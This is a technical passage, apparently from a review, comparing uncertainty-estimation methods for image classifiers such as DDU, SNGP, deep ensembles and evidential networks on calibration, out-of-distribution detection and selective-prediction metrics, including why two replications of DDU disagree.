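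On CIFAR-10, with a spectrally normalized Wide-ResNet-28-10, the Gaussians classified 95.88% of the test images correctly and the softmax layer 95.97%. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.12% for the Gaussians and 2.23% for the softmax layer. The Gaussians' ECE equals their error rate, as one would expect if they assigned almost 100% confidence to nearly every prediction.

Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary and ambiguous digits, shows the strengths and weaknesses of each score. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ensemble of digit classifiers, drew several labels for each ambiguous digit from its predictions, and used its mutual information to filter out junk images.

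Density was far better than softmax entropy at detecting pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the ordinary ones, but the densities of the two groups overlapped. If a digit has two equally plausible labels, even the best classifier will be wrong half the time. Most of the unavoidable errors on Dirty-MNIST therefore fall on images that can't be distinguished from easy ones by density. The experiment supports both the developers' case for using two scores and the criticism of density as an error score.

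They also checked how the scores change as the training set grows. If density reflects epistemic uncertainty, the density of test images should rise with more training data, while softmax entropy, which reflects their ambiguity, should stay about the same. On CIFAR-10, the average log-density of the test images rose from −1,715 with 10% of the training data to −325 with all of it. Average softmax entropy showed no clear trend, at 0.32 with 10% of the data, 0.23 with 20% and 0.27 with all of it. The pattern was similar on Dirty-MNIST, although they tested only three training set sizes for each dataset.

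In active learning, it helps if a score ignores ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled images of ordinary digits and had each method repeatedly choose five more to label from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Softmax entropy favours ambiguous images, from which the network learns little, and accuracy never rose above about 50% when it was used to choose. With DDU's density, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled images. Density also did better than the predictive entropy of a three-member ensemble, though the ensemble's mutual information also did well.

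### What if one number must decide?

Correctness AUROC requires a single ranking of all inputs, and Postels and colleagues ranked them by density when they tested DDU. Their result is a good reason not to use density alone to find errors, but it doesn't measure how well DDU's two-step procedure works.

The two-step procedure measures ambiguity by the softmax entropy of one network, so on familiar images it should rank errors about as well as the softmax baseline. We see no reason to expect it to match an ensemble on these images.

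*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* warns that adding the two scores to get one number works poorly because the density term is usually much larger. With ten classes, softmax entropy can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. The CIFAR-10 log-densities above came from a ResNet-18, which has 512 features before its output layer. If those features were exactly Gaussian within each class, the log-density would have a standard deviation of √(512/2), or 16, among images of the same class. The sum would therefore rank images almost entirely by density.

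Rescaling the scores helps only if one knows how much weight to give each. One could fit the weights to a set of known errors. If those errors all come from familiar images, density will probably get little weight, because it predicts errors on such images poorly. The combined score could then miss unfamiliar inputs. If the set also includes unfamiliar inputs, the weights will depend on which kinds it includes and how many.

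### The Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet

The Mahalanobis detector, one of the nineteen methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, shows on ImageNet how much the two abilities can differ. Like DDU, it describes each class by a Gaussian in the feature space, but it uses the same covariance for all classes and measures distances in several layers instead of one. It also changes each image slightly before scoring it, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate. A logistic regression, trained on a balanced set of clean and corrupted images, then combines the distances from all the layers into one score. No other method in the benchmark uses this set of images.

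The tuned detector was the best of the 18 methods tested on ImageNet at telling clean images from mildly corrupted ones. DDU, which was not tuned in this way, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. The tuning therefore probably contributed more to the detector's lead than the Gaussians did.

On clean images, however, the Mahalanobis detector could not tell the classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones. It also did worst at deciding when to abstain, and it did not pick out ambiguous images. The benchmark measures ambiguity by how much human annotators disagree about an image's label. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with this disagreement, while almost all the other methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with it.

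The detector may miss the classifier's mistakes because its logistic regression learns its weights by separating clean images from corrupted ones. In that training, a clean image counts the same whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. Blur and noise may also be easiest to detect in the early layers, where the features are less informative about the class.

### Pairing two scores

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* treats the detector's insensitivity to ambiguity as a strength. If one score responds only to unfamiliarity, a second can measure ambiguity without duplicating it. The paper suggests pairing the Mahalanobis score with the output of an ordinary classifier, much as DDU pairs density with softmax entropy. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score and the classifier's output had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

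The usual way of splitting an ensemble's uncertainty, into mutual information and average entropy, gives much less distinct scores. The benchmark computed both for twelve methods that, like ensembles, produce a range of predictions for each input. The rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but the benchmark estimates that part at no more than 0.45, using a different split.

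This overlap may explain why ensembles ranked errors so well in tests on corrupted CIFAR images, where Postels and colleagues scored them by mutual information. If mutual information also rises on ambiguous images in practice, it can flag the errors that ambiguity causes. The overlap would then help ensembles rank errors with a single number, even though it makes them bad at separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

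Two scores with a low correlation are useful together only if each one works, since even a random number would be uncorrelated with the classifier's entropy. The Mahalanobis detector no longer performed best when the corruption became one level more severe. DDU's density needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it did badly on the same task. The proposal is promising but still needs a detector that works on shifts it was not tuned for.

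Even with a good detector, deciding whether to answer or abstain requires combining the familiarity score with the classifier's confidence. One option is a formula by Liu and colleagues that averages the classifier's prediction with a uniform one, weighting the classifier's prediction by the probability that the input is familiar. Suppose there are ten classes, and the classifier is 99% confident about an image that has only a 10% chance of being familiar. The combined confidence is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%. For an ambiguous image with a 98% chance of being familiar and a classifier confidence of 55%, the combined confidence is 54%, so the unfamiliar image correctly ranks as riskier. The formula assumes that the classifier can only guess on unfamiliar inputs, which is too pessimistic for mildly corrupted images.

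The result also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. A detector trained on a balanced set, like the Mahalanobis detector, in effect assumes that half of all inputs are unfamiliar. If the true share is 1%, Bayes' rule raises the first image's chance of being familiar from 10% to 92%. Its combined confidence rises from 19% to 92%, so it now ranks as safer than the ambiguous image. To combine the scores this way, a user therefore has to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs will occur, which can't be learned from the training data.

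## Which is better at deciding when to abstain?

In 2024 results on familiar ImageNet images, a deep ensemble was slightly better at deciding when to abstain than SNGP or DDU, but an ordinary softmax classifier was nearly as good as any of them. The choice of measure can change a method's rank considerably. PostNet, for example, was second of 18 methods at ranking its errors but 13th by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve.

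### From a threshold to a curve

To abstain, a model needs a threshold τ on its uncertainty u(x). It answers when u(x) is at most τ and otherwise passes the input to a person or another system. Each threshold gives one coverage and one accuracy:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(u(x) \le \tau\big), \qquad \text{accuracy}(\tau) = P\big(\hat y = y \mid u(x) \le \tau\big).$$

Raising τ from the lowest uncertainty to the highest traces the accuracy-coverage curve, and AUAC is the area under it. Accuracy and coverage both matter because, as *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (2023) points out, a good score should reject mistakes without rejecting everything.

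The model's overall accuracy a limits what any score can achieve. A random order gives a flat curve at height a. A perfect order gives an accuracy of 1 until coverage reaches a, and a/c at any higher coverage c, so its area is

$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a\,(1 - \ln a).$$

For a classifier that is right 78.5% of the time, a random order gives an AUAC of 0.785 and a perfect order gives 0.975. At 96% accuracy, which is typical for CIFAR-10, the range from random to perfect is only 0.960 to 0.999.

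AUAC also gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels too low for the model to be useful. An alternative is to fix the accuracy a task requires and measure how many inputs the model can answer at that accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) applied this measure, among others, to 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*.

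The right threshold for abstaining depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. If a wrong answer has a loss of L and a referral has a loss of R, answering is better than referring when the chance of an error is below R/L. A clinic that considers a wrong diagnosis 50 times as bad as a second opinion should refer every image with more than a 2% chance of error. This rule requires the probability of an error, so a clinic that uses a density must first convert it into one.

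### Two invented models

Suppose models A and B each label ten images, and we rank each model's labels from least to most uncertain. Model A gets nine right, and its one error ranks seventh. Model B gets seven right, but its three errors rank last.

| Coverage | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 60% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| 80% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 90% | 0.889 | 0.778 |
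| 100% | 0.900 | 0.700 |

Model B perfectly separates its errors from its correct predictions, with a correctness AUROC of 1, compared with 0.667 for model A. But model A has the higher AUAC, 0.952 against 0.935, because it makes fewer errors.

Which model is better depends on the accuracy required or the share of images that must be answered, so neither number is enough to choose between them. If the required accuracy is 95%, model B can answer 70% of the images and model A only 60%. But model A is better when 90% of the images must be answered, because it will be right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for model B.

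Deep ensembles, with their higher accuracy, are often in the position of model A when the comparison is with a single network.

### Familiar images from ImageNet

On clean ImageNet images, the softmax baseline in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* was 78.5% accurate. Most of the 18 methods had a correctness AUROC within 0.014 of the baseline's. A difference of 0.014 means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, a method ranks 14 more or 14 fewer in the right order than the baseline does. Every method except the Mahalanobis detector had an AUAC above 0.91, and most AUACs were within 0.03 of one another.

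The paper shows the individual scores as bars, without printing their values. The table ranks some of the methods by their bars.

| Method | Rank by correctness AUROC | Rank by AUAC |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning (EDL) | 1 | 11 |
| PostNet | 2 | 13 |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 5 | 3 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 6 | 8 |
| SNGP | 8 | 10 |
| Softmax baseline | 10 | 6 |
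| DDU | 13 | 15 |
| Correctness prediction | 15 | 12 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 18 | 18 |

The ensemble has the highest AUAC. Only EDL and PostNet have a higher correctness AUROC, and both are less accurate. The ensemble also ranks its errors slightly better than the baseline does, so its lead doesn't come from accuracy alone. But the margin is small, and the ensemble's results probably have no error bars, so its lead over MC dropout could be due to chance.

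SNGP ranks two places above the baseline by correctness AUROC but four places below it by AUAC. Slightly lower accuracy than the baseline would explain this difference. The Gaussian process layer without spectral normalization ranks above SNGP on both measures, so these rankings provide no evidence that preserving distances helps a model abstain on familiar images.

DDU's rankings reflect the network's ordinary output, not feature density, which the benchmark used only for OOD detection. They fit the expectation that DDU's softmax entropy should rank errors on familiar images about as well as the baseline's.

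Two other methods address abstention more directly. Correctness prediction adds an output to the network and trains it to estimate the probability that the predicted label is right. Loss prediction instead trains the added output to estimate the size of the classifier's loss. Both methods also need only one pass, but on ImageNet they rank below the softmax baseline on both measures. The added outputs are trained on the classifier's performance on its own training images. If the classifier labels most of those images correctly, there are few mistakes to learn from, which may be why these methods do poorly.

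*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* calls abstention on familiar images a saturated task. It is saturated in the sense that the methods are hard to tell apart, but they are probably not close to perfect. At the baseline's accuracy, an AUAC of 0.91 is only about two thirds of the way from a random ordering to a perfect one. No method can close all of the remaining gap, because some images are ambiguous.

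### Which of the ensemble's scores to use

How an ensemble compares depends on the score used to decide when to abstain. On ImageNet, measures of disagreement between the members, such as mutual information, were worse at ranking an ensemble's errors than the benchmark's other scores, including the entropy and top probability of the averaged prediction. The same was true on corrupted images and on mixtures of clean and corrupted ones. Someone using an ensemble to decide when to abstain should therefore not rely on disagreement alone.

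This supports the suspicion that Postels and colleagues, by using mutual information, understated the ensemble's lead over the DUMs in rAULC, a measure of selective accuracy, on corrupted CIFAR images. However, the members of the ImageNet ensemble probably shared their starting weights, which may have made their disagreement less informative than usual.

### Familiar images from smaller datasets

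On CIFAR-10, almost every method in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* has an AUAC above 0.99, mainly because the classifiers make few mistakes, so measures that adjust for accuracy are more informative. The deep ensemble did best on both rAULC and E-AURC. E-AURC is the AUAC of a perfect ordering minus the model's own AUAC, so lower is better. Correctness AUROC was mostly within 0.02 of the baseline's, with the best methods at about 0.95. Methods that produce several predictions per input tended to do better than deterministic ones, but they need more compute.

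An earlier test on handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. *SDE-Net* (2020), which introduced a network with random noise in its layers, reports how well several methods detected their own mistakes on MNIST. The ensemble had a correctness AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 94.3% for a single network's confidence and 91.8% for a method labelled PN. PN is probably a prior network, which predicts a Dirichlet distribution in one pass.

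Digit classifiers make very few mistakes, so the area under the precision-recall curve, with mistakes as the positives, is a harder test. The ensemble scored 41.4%, PN 33.4% and the single network 31.9%. The spread was 4.6 points for PN and 8.3 for the single network, so the 1.5-point gap between them means little. No spread is available for the ensemble. PN is also not a distance-based method, so these results are only weak evidence about DUMs in general.

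The way a single network is trained may matter as much as the uncertainty method added to it. Galil and colleagues found that classifiers trained by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, consistently gave better uncertainty estimates than classifiers trained in other ways. Some vision transformers did better still. *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* adjusts the training penalty on confident predictions to the difficulty of each example. At the same rejection rate, its networks were much more accurate on the remaining images than networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy or with the same penalty for every example. An ensemble's small lead over an ordinary classifier might disappear if the single network were trained in one of these ways.

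### Why PostNet and EDL lose their lead

Evidential methods such as PostNet and EDL predict a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. PostNet uses a density in feature space, while EDL converts the logits directly into evidence for each class.

Both methods rank their errors considerably better than the ensemble does, but they classify fewer images correctly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* describes this as a trade-off and reports that the two methods lose their advantage when held to similar accuracy.

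Making an extra error can raise a classifier's correctness AUROC. Suppose a model labels ten images and, when they are ranked from least to most uncertain, the sixth and ninth labels are wrong. A second model is identical except that it also mislabels the third image and assigns it the highest uncertainty. Its accuracy is lower than the first model's (70% against 80%), but its AUROC is higher (0.81 against 0.75).

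| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Correctness AUROC | 0.750 | 0.810 |
| AUAC | 0.914 | 0.872 |
| rAULC | 0.677 | 0.730 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The second model has a higher correctness AUROC because its new error is easy to spot. But it is less accurate than the first at 50%, 80% and 100% coverage and no more accurate at any other level, so there is no reason to prefer it.

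The example also shows that adjusting for accuracy does not always remove the problem, since rAULC ranks the second model higher and E-AURC the first. The rankings differ because rAULC divides by the distance between a random and a perfect order, which is larger for a model with more errors, while E-AURC only subtracts the score of a perfect order. On ImageNet, the two measures rank the methods quite differently, including PostNet and SNGP.

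Across the methods in the benchmark, AUAC correlated strongly with accuracy (0.82) and less with correctness AUROC (0.36). Correctness AUROC and accuracy had a correlation of −0.24, so methods whose uncertainty better separated correct from incorrect predictions tended weakly to be less accurate.

The benchmark's tuning for correctness AUROC may have contributed to this. If a method can improve its ranking by giving up accuracy, such tuning will favour settings that do so. Evidential methods have an extra penalty that affects both accuracy and ranking, which in EDL pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. With this penalty at its usual maximum strength of 1, the network could not learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes at all, so the benchmark used 0.001. Tuning for AUAC might have produced more accurate evidential networks with a smaller lead in correctness AUROC.

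PostNet still ranked errors on ImageNet better than any other DUM, but in tests on corrupted CIFAR images by Postels and colleagues, it ranked them worse than the ensemble. The two studies used different datasets, training and tuning, and we can't tell which explains the difference.

### Does the threshold survive a shift?

A model that abstains well on familiar images may abstain poorly on corrupted ones. On ImageNet, correctness AUROC stayed almost constant as corruption became more severe, even though accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level. On CIFAR-10, correctness AUROC fell along with accuracy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* suggests that ImageNet's much wider range of training images may explain the difference. On each dataset, every method except the Mahalanobis detector followed the same pattern, so the pattern favours neither ensembles nor DUMs.

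AUAC fell as accuracy fell on both datasets. On ImageNet, the gap between AUAC and accuracy grew with severity, and the paper concludes that the uncertainty estimates became relatively better at abstention. Part of this growth comes from the drop in accuracy itself, because a model with more errors has more to gain from abstaining. The largest possible gap at accuracy a is −a ln a, which is 0.19 at an accuracy of 78.5% and 0.35 at 25%. The steady correctness AUROC is better evidence that the ranking of predictions did not get worse.

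However, a good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold. Suppose a threshold makes a model answer 80% of clean images, and 95% of those answers are right. Corruption then lowers the model's overall accuracy to 50% but leaves the distribution of its uncertainty values unchanged. The model still answers 80% of the images, but at most 62.5% (50/80) of its answers can be right, even if it ranks the images perfectly. AUAC does not reflect this failure because it is computed over every threshold, including ones the user could find only with labelled corrupted images.

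The threshold keeps working only if uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. If the score is a probability, this means staying calibrated under shift, which SNGP did well on corrupted CIFAR images in its developers' tests. But on clean ImageNet images, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* ranks SNGP only 13th of 18 by ECE, one place above the softmax baseline, while DDU is third and the ensemble sixth. DDU probably ranks high largely because it fits a temperature on held-out images. In the same tests, temperature scaling greatly improved the baseline's ECE but barely changed its correctness AUROC.

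### When some of the inputs are unfamiliar

In practice, a model may receive both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It then has two reasons to abstain, and each referral made for one reason leaves one fewer for the other.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* measured correctness AUROC on mixtures of clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet, EDL and PostNet led in every mixture, and their lead grew as the corruption became more severe. On CIFAR-10, all the methods got worse as severity increased.

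The Mahalanobis detector, which can't find errors among clean images, did better on the ImageNet mixtures. Corrupted images are more often wrong, so recognizing corruption helps to find errors, but only up to a point. At the second level of severity, accuracy falls by 27%. A detector that separated clean from corrupted images perfectly, but ranked errors at random within each half, would have a correctness AUROC of only 0.62. (It would be 0.65 if the 27% means percentage points.)

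These mixtures test novelty detection only mildly, because the classifier still labels many of the corrupted images correctly. If an input belongs to none of the classes, every label is wrong, and the balance then depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs. In a made-up example, a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, may refer 150 of them, and is right on 90% of the familiar ones.

One score, similar to an ideal feature density, flags every unfamiliar input but ranks the familiar ones at random. The other, similar to softmax entropy, flags two thirds of the errors on familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar inputs. The last column shows a two-step rule that refers all the unfamiliar inputs first, then uses the second score to choose the remaining referrals. The same share of its familiar referrals are errors as with the second score alone. The figures are accuracy on the inputs the classifier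 answers.

| Unfamiliar inputs | No abstention | Novelty score | Error score | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| 15% | 76.5% | 90.0% | 87.8% | 90.0% |

Abstaining by novelty score raises accuracy to the level the classifier reaches on familiar inputs, but no higher. The error score is much better when unfamiliar inputs are rare, but the novelty score is better once they make up more than about 11% of the total. The two-step rule is at least as good as either score in every row, although this depends on a perfect novelty detector. In the first step, a real detector would refer some familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

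This conflict also appears in the ImageNet results, but weakly. Across methods, OOD AUROC had a correlation of −0.27 with AUAC and −0.25 with correctness AUROC, so methods that were better at detecting corruption tended to be slightly worse at abstaining on clean images.

The mixed-data test did not use DDU's density, so it did not evaluate the two-step rule that DDU's developers recommend. A fairer test would use that rule for DDU and allow an ensemble the same number of referrals. It would also have to vary the share of unfamiliar inputs, since which method is better may change between 1% and 15%.

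## How far do architecture and hyperparameters change the result?

Two teams trained DDU on CIFAR-10 and tested how well its feature density detects the house numbers of SVHN. Mukhoti and colleagues, who developed DDU, measured an AUROC of 97.86%, while Postels and colleagues measured 66.3%. The gap of nearly 32 points is more than four times the larger of the two spreads, so chance can't explain it. It is also larger than any gap either team found between a DUM and an ensemble in its OOD tests on CIFAR.

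### Two versions of DDU

The teams made different choices at almost every step.

| | Mukhoti and colleagues | Postels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 in the main text, ResNet-18 in the appendix |
| Changes to the backbone | Average pooling in the shortcuts, leaky ReLU | None mentioned |
| Spectral-normalization coefficient | 3 on Dirty-MNIST, not stated for CIFAR-10 | 7 |
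| Training | SGD, 350 epochs (as stated for the softmax baseline) | Adam with dropout, 400 epochs |
| Features | Output of the last convolutional layer | 100 numbers |
| Fitting the Gaussians | One pass through the training set | 100 epochs |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95.97% | 88.4% |
| OOD AUROC on SVHN | 97.86 ± 0.19 | 66.3 ± 7.3 |

The developers' own tests suggest that the backbone does not explain the gap. With a ResNet-50, DDU still scored 94.77. Feature density reached 89.25 even on VGG-16, which has no residual connections and therefore little protection against feature collapse. The developers did not test a ResNet-18 on this pair of datasets, so that network could account for some of the gap if Postels and colleagues used it.

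The spectral-normalization coefficient is also an unlikely cause. A coefficient of 7 is a looser constraint than a coefficient of 3, but feature density still scored 96.08 when Mukhoti and colleagues removed spectral normalization from their Wide-ResNet, so loosening the constraint should not lower the score much below that.

The effects of DDU's changes to the backbone are harder to judge, because its developers did not test them separately. When a block in a residual network reduces the resolution of the internal image, the shortcut around the block has to shrink the image too. The usual shortcut keeps one pixel from each two-by-two patch, whereas DDU's averages all four. DDU also replaces ordinary ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by 0.01. Both changes let more information through. The averaging can't be essential for a decent score, because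 VGG-16 gets one without any shortcuts.

Weaker training alone doesn't ruin feature density. Postels and colleagues' classifier makes almost three times as many mistakes as the developers' does, and a weaker classifier may well have less informative features. But Postels and colleagues' MIR network, which also used class Gaussians, was only slightly more accurate than this classifier (88.9%) and scored 91.6 on the same test.

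Two remaining explanations fit the results, but neither team tested them. One is the width of the feature space. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and Postels and colleagues used 100. A classifier needs only nine directions to separate ten classes, and it may keep little else in a narrow layer. MIR would suffer less because its second network has to reconstruct the image. This guess also fits DDU's smaller shortfall after training on CIFAR-100, since a classifier with 100 classes has to preserve more. In that test, DDU scored 80.9 on house numbers, and the developers' ResNet-50 scored 87.34.

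The teams also fitted the Gaussians differently. Mukhoti and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of each class directly. Postels and colleagues did the same on MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 they describe training the mixture for 100 epochs with 64 batches. If this was an iterative fit, it could have stopped at a poor solution, which could explain the large spread between runs. Postels and colleagues say they used public code for DUQ, SNGP and DUE, but they name none for DDU.

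Before DDU, a 2020 paper led by Janis Postels fitted densities to the features of an unconstrained ResNet. Mukhoti and colleagues cite its AUROC as 74% on the same pair of datasets and attribute this partly to feature collapse. But their own unconstrained network scored 96.08%, so the missing constraint alone does not explain the lower figure.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* tested DDU again in 2024, but it used corrupted images as OOD data, so it does not show which SVHN score is typical. A useful replication would start from the developers' code and change the feature width, the optimizer and the density fit one at a time.

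### What tuning by validation loss can miss

Postels and colleagues tuned DDU using its validation loss, which comes from the softmax layer and doesn't involve the Gaussians, so they could not have detected a bad density from it. Their DDU network also classified CIFAR-10 images slightly more accurately than the softmax baseline did (88.4% against 88.2%), so a user without OOD examples would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

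The same procedure had a more drastic result for DUQ, where the best weight for the gradient penalty was zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, according to the appendix. The DUQ in their comparisons therefore had no explicit safeguard against feature collapse, and its weak results on CIFAR-10 and corrupted versions of that dataset are poor evidence about DUQ as its developers designed it.

### Does stronger regularization help?

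Postels and colleagues also tested directly whether regularization strength affects error ranking. They trained small networks on MNIST at various regularization strengths, rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20, and computed one rAULC over all the angles. The table gives the correlation between each method's regularization setting and its rAULC. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the values, and Spearman's uses only their order.

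| Method | Setting | Pearson | Spearman | Stronger regularization goes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Weight of the gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 | Worse error ranking |
| DDU | Spectral-normalization coefficient | −0.30 | −0.43 | Slightly better error ranking |
| SNGP | Spectral-normalization coefficient | 0.58 | 0.61 | Worse error ranking |
| MIR | Weight of the reconstruction loss | 0.76 | 0.96 | Better error ranking |

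The signs for DDU and SNGP are easy to misread because a smaller coefficient means a stronger constraint. The last column is based on the assumption that the correlations use the coefficient itself. The paper labels them correlations with "regularization strength", which could mean the opposite direction. But it concludes that only MIR shows a clear positive correlation with strength, and SNGP's 0.58 fits that conclusion better if it refers to the coefficient.

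On this reading, methods designed to preserve distances do not reliably improve when distance preservation is enforced more strongly. The error rankings of DUQ and SNGP get worse, but the evidence for SNGP and DDU is weak. If the test used the eleven coefficients that the appendix lists for tuning, a Pearson correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. SNGP's correlation falls just short of that, and DDU's is far below it.

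A correlation can also be zero for a setting that matters a great deal, as when a method does best at a medium strength and equally badly at both extremes. Nor does a correlation measure the size of an effect, so −0.83 could describe a large drop in rAULC or a steady decline in the third decimal place.

The test's design raises further doubts. The network is a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 100 units, and the paper mentions no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalization does not protect against feature collapse. On the two moons dataset, Mukhoti and colleagues found that with residual connections, a fully connected network's feature density was high only near the data, but that it was unreliable without them.

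Rotation is also an awkward shift to test on, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and a network that confidently calls it a 9 is marked wrong. At the largest angles, a network must therefore assign low confidence to some correct readings to score well on error ranking.

Postels and colleagues repeated the test on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, for every method except DDU, and they also measured OOD detection. In both cases they report that regularization strength mattered for MIR and MC dropout but not for the methods that constrain distances. They did not include deep ensembles.

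### Training the encoder and the uncertainty head

Charpentier and colleagues varied one design choice at a time in two DUMs, NatPN and DUE. They ran most tests on CIFAR-100 and averaged results over five seeds. Their OOD scores are averages over five datasets: SVHN, STL10, faces from CelebA, tissue slides from Camelyon, and a badly scaled version of SVHN. Nearly every model scores 100% on the last, which raises the averages and shrinks the differences between models by about a fifth.

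The default procedure first trains the encoder as an ordinary classifier, then adds the uncertainty head and trains both together. Sequential training instead freezes the encoder and trains only the head. For NatPN on a ResNet-18, joint training raised the epistemic OOD AUROC from 53.49 to 63.94 but lowered accuracy by about one point. Resetting the last layer before joint training raised the AUROC further, to 69.02.

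DUE's average was almost the same with joint training (74.7) as with sequential training (74.8). Charpentier and colleagues recommend joint training for DUMs in general, but their results support this mainly for NatPN. DDU fits its density after training, much like the sequential version of NatPN. However, DDU's class Gaussians are far easier to fit than NatPN's flexible density, so the NatPN result may not apply to DDU.

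Even with joint training, NatPN tended to score faces as more familiar than its own test images, with an AUROC of 28.9 on CelebA. An average of 63.94 can therefore include a dataset on which detection is much worse than chance.

Separate learning rates for the encoder and the head improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates for DUE, and Brier score and epistemic OOD detection for NatPN. One plausible reason is that the pretrained encoder needs only small adjustments, while the head starts from scratch. The best rates can differ widely. The appendix lists a head rate 500 times the encoder's for NatPN and equal rates for DUE, but reverses this for some experiments.

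NatPN's density model mattered more than either of these choices. Replacing the original's simple density model with a more flexible one raised epistemic AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 50.95 to 72.85, while accuracy rose by only half a point. The NatPN in these experiments is therefore considerably stronger than the original.

The choice of prior had little effect. Across five kernels for DUE's Gaussian process, the OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 stayed between 75.70 and 76.15. Changing the number of imaginary observations in NatPN's prior gave no consistent improvement. The exception was a strong penalty for confident predictions, which hurt performance most when the training labels contained little noise. This makes sense because confidence is usually justified on clean data.

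### Pretraining and the backbone

The largest gains came from pretraining on more data. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. NatPN's OOD AUROC uses its epistemic score, but DUE has only a predictive score.

| Pretraining | NatPN accuracy | NatPN OOD AUROC | DUE accuracy | DUE OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.45 | 85.81 | 72.41 | 80.04 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.25 | 78.50 | 63.86 | 72.44 |
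| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.31 | 76.91 | 76.38 | 81.71 |
| ImageNet | 84.22 | 89.08 | 82.42 | 90.24 |

Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raises NatPN's AUROC from 76.91 to 89.08 and DUE's from 81.71 to 90.24. These gains are far larger than most of the gaps between DUMs and ensembles on CIFAR. Accuracy also rises by eight points for NatPN and six for DUE.

Comparing ImageNet with CIFAR-100 pretraining overstates the benefit of ImageNet for NatPN, because NatPN does better with no pretraining than with CIFAR-100 pretraining. ImageNet pretraining adds only 3.3 points of AUROC over no pretraining. Charpentier and colleagues trained the networks without pretraining jointly for 200 epochs instead of the default 20, to make sure that they converged. This longer joint training may explain why NatPN did so well without pretraining.

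The gains also depend on the OOD data. On house numbers, ImageNet pretraining raises NatPN's epistemic AUROC from 65.7 to 92.0. On faces, NatPN's score rises only from 58.1 to 64.8, below the 76.2 it reaches with no pretraining, and DUE's score falls slightly, from 74.6 to 72.2.

The study includes no ensemble, so we can't tell whether one would gain as much from pretraining. There is reason to expect some gain, because Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration under shift. Comparing an ImageNet-pretrained DUM with an ensemble trained from scratch would therefore measure the effect of pretraining as much as the effect of the method.

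Newer and larger backbones usually helped too. NatPN's epistemic AUROC was 81.79 on a ResNet-18 with 11.6 million parameters, and 90.23 on Swin-T, a transformer with 28.2 million. Larger backbones were not always more accurate, though. EfficientNetV2-S was four points more accurate than the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in the table above, despite having fewer than the ResNet-50's 25.5 million parameters.

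Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised NatPN's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs by 7.3 points with the epistemic score but lowered it by 2.5 points with the predictive score. Swin-T was the only backbone that did not score 100% on the badly scaled house numbers, which should be the easiest test.

Adding dimensions to the feature space tended to improve accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, especially for NatPN. But on tissue slides, too many dimensions made NatPN's training numerically unstable and worsened its OOD detection. DUE was less sensitive to the number of dimensions. The number that is best for accuracy may therefore be too high for the density model.

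### When preserving distances costs accuracy

Charpentier and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-18: one without residual connections, one with them, and one with both residual connections and spectral normalization. These distance constraints could improve OOD detection on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 and Camelyon. They also made the classifiers less accurate on shifted images.

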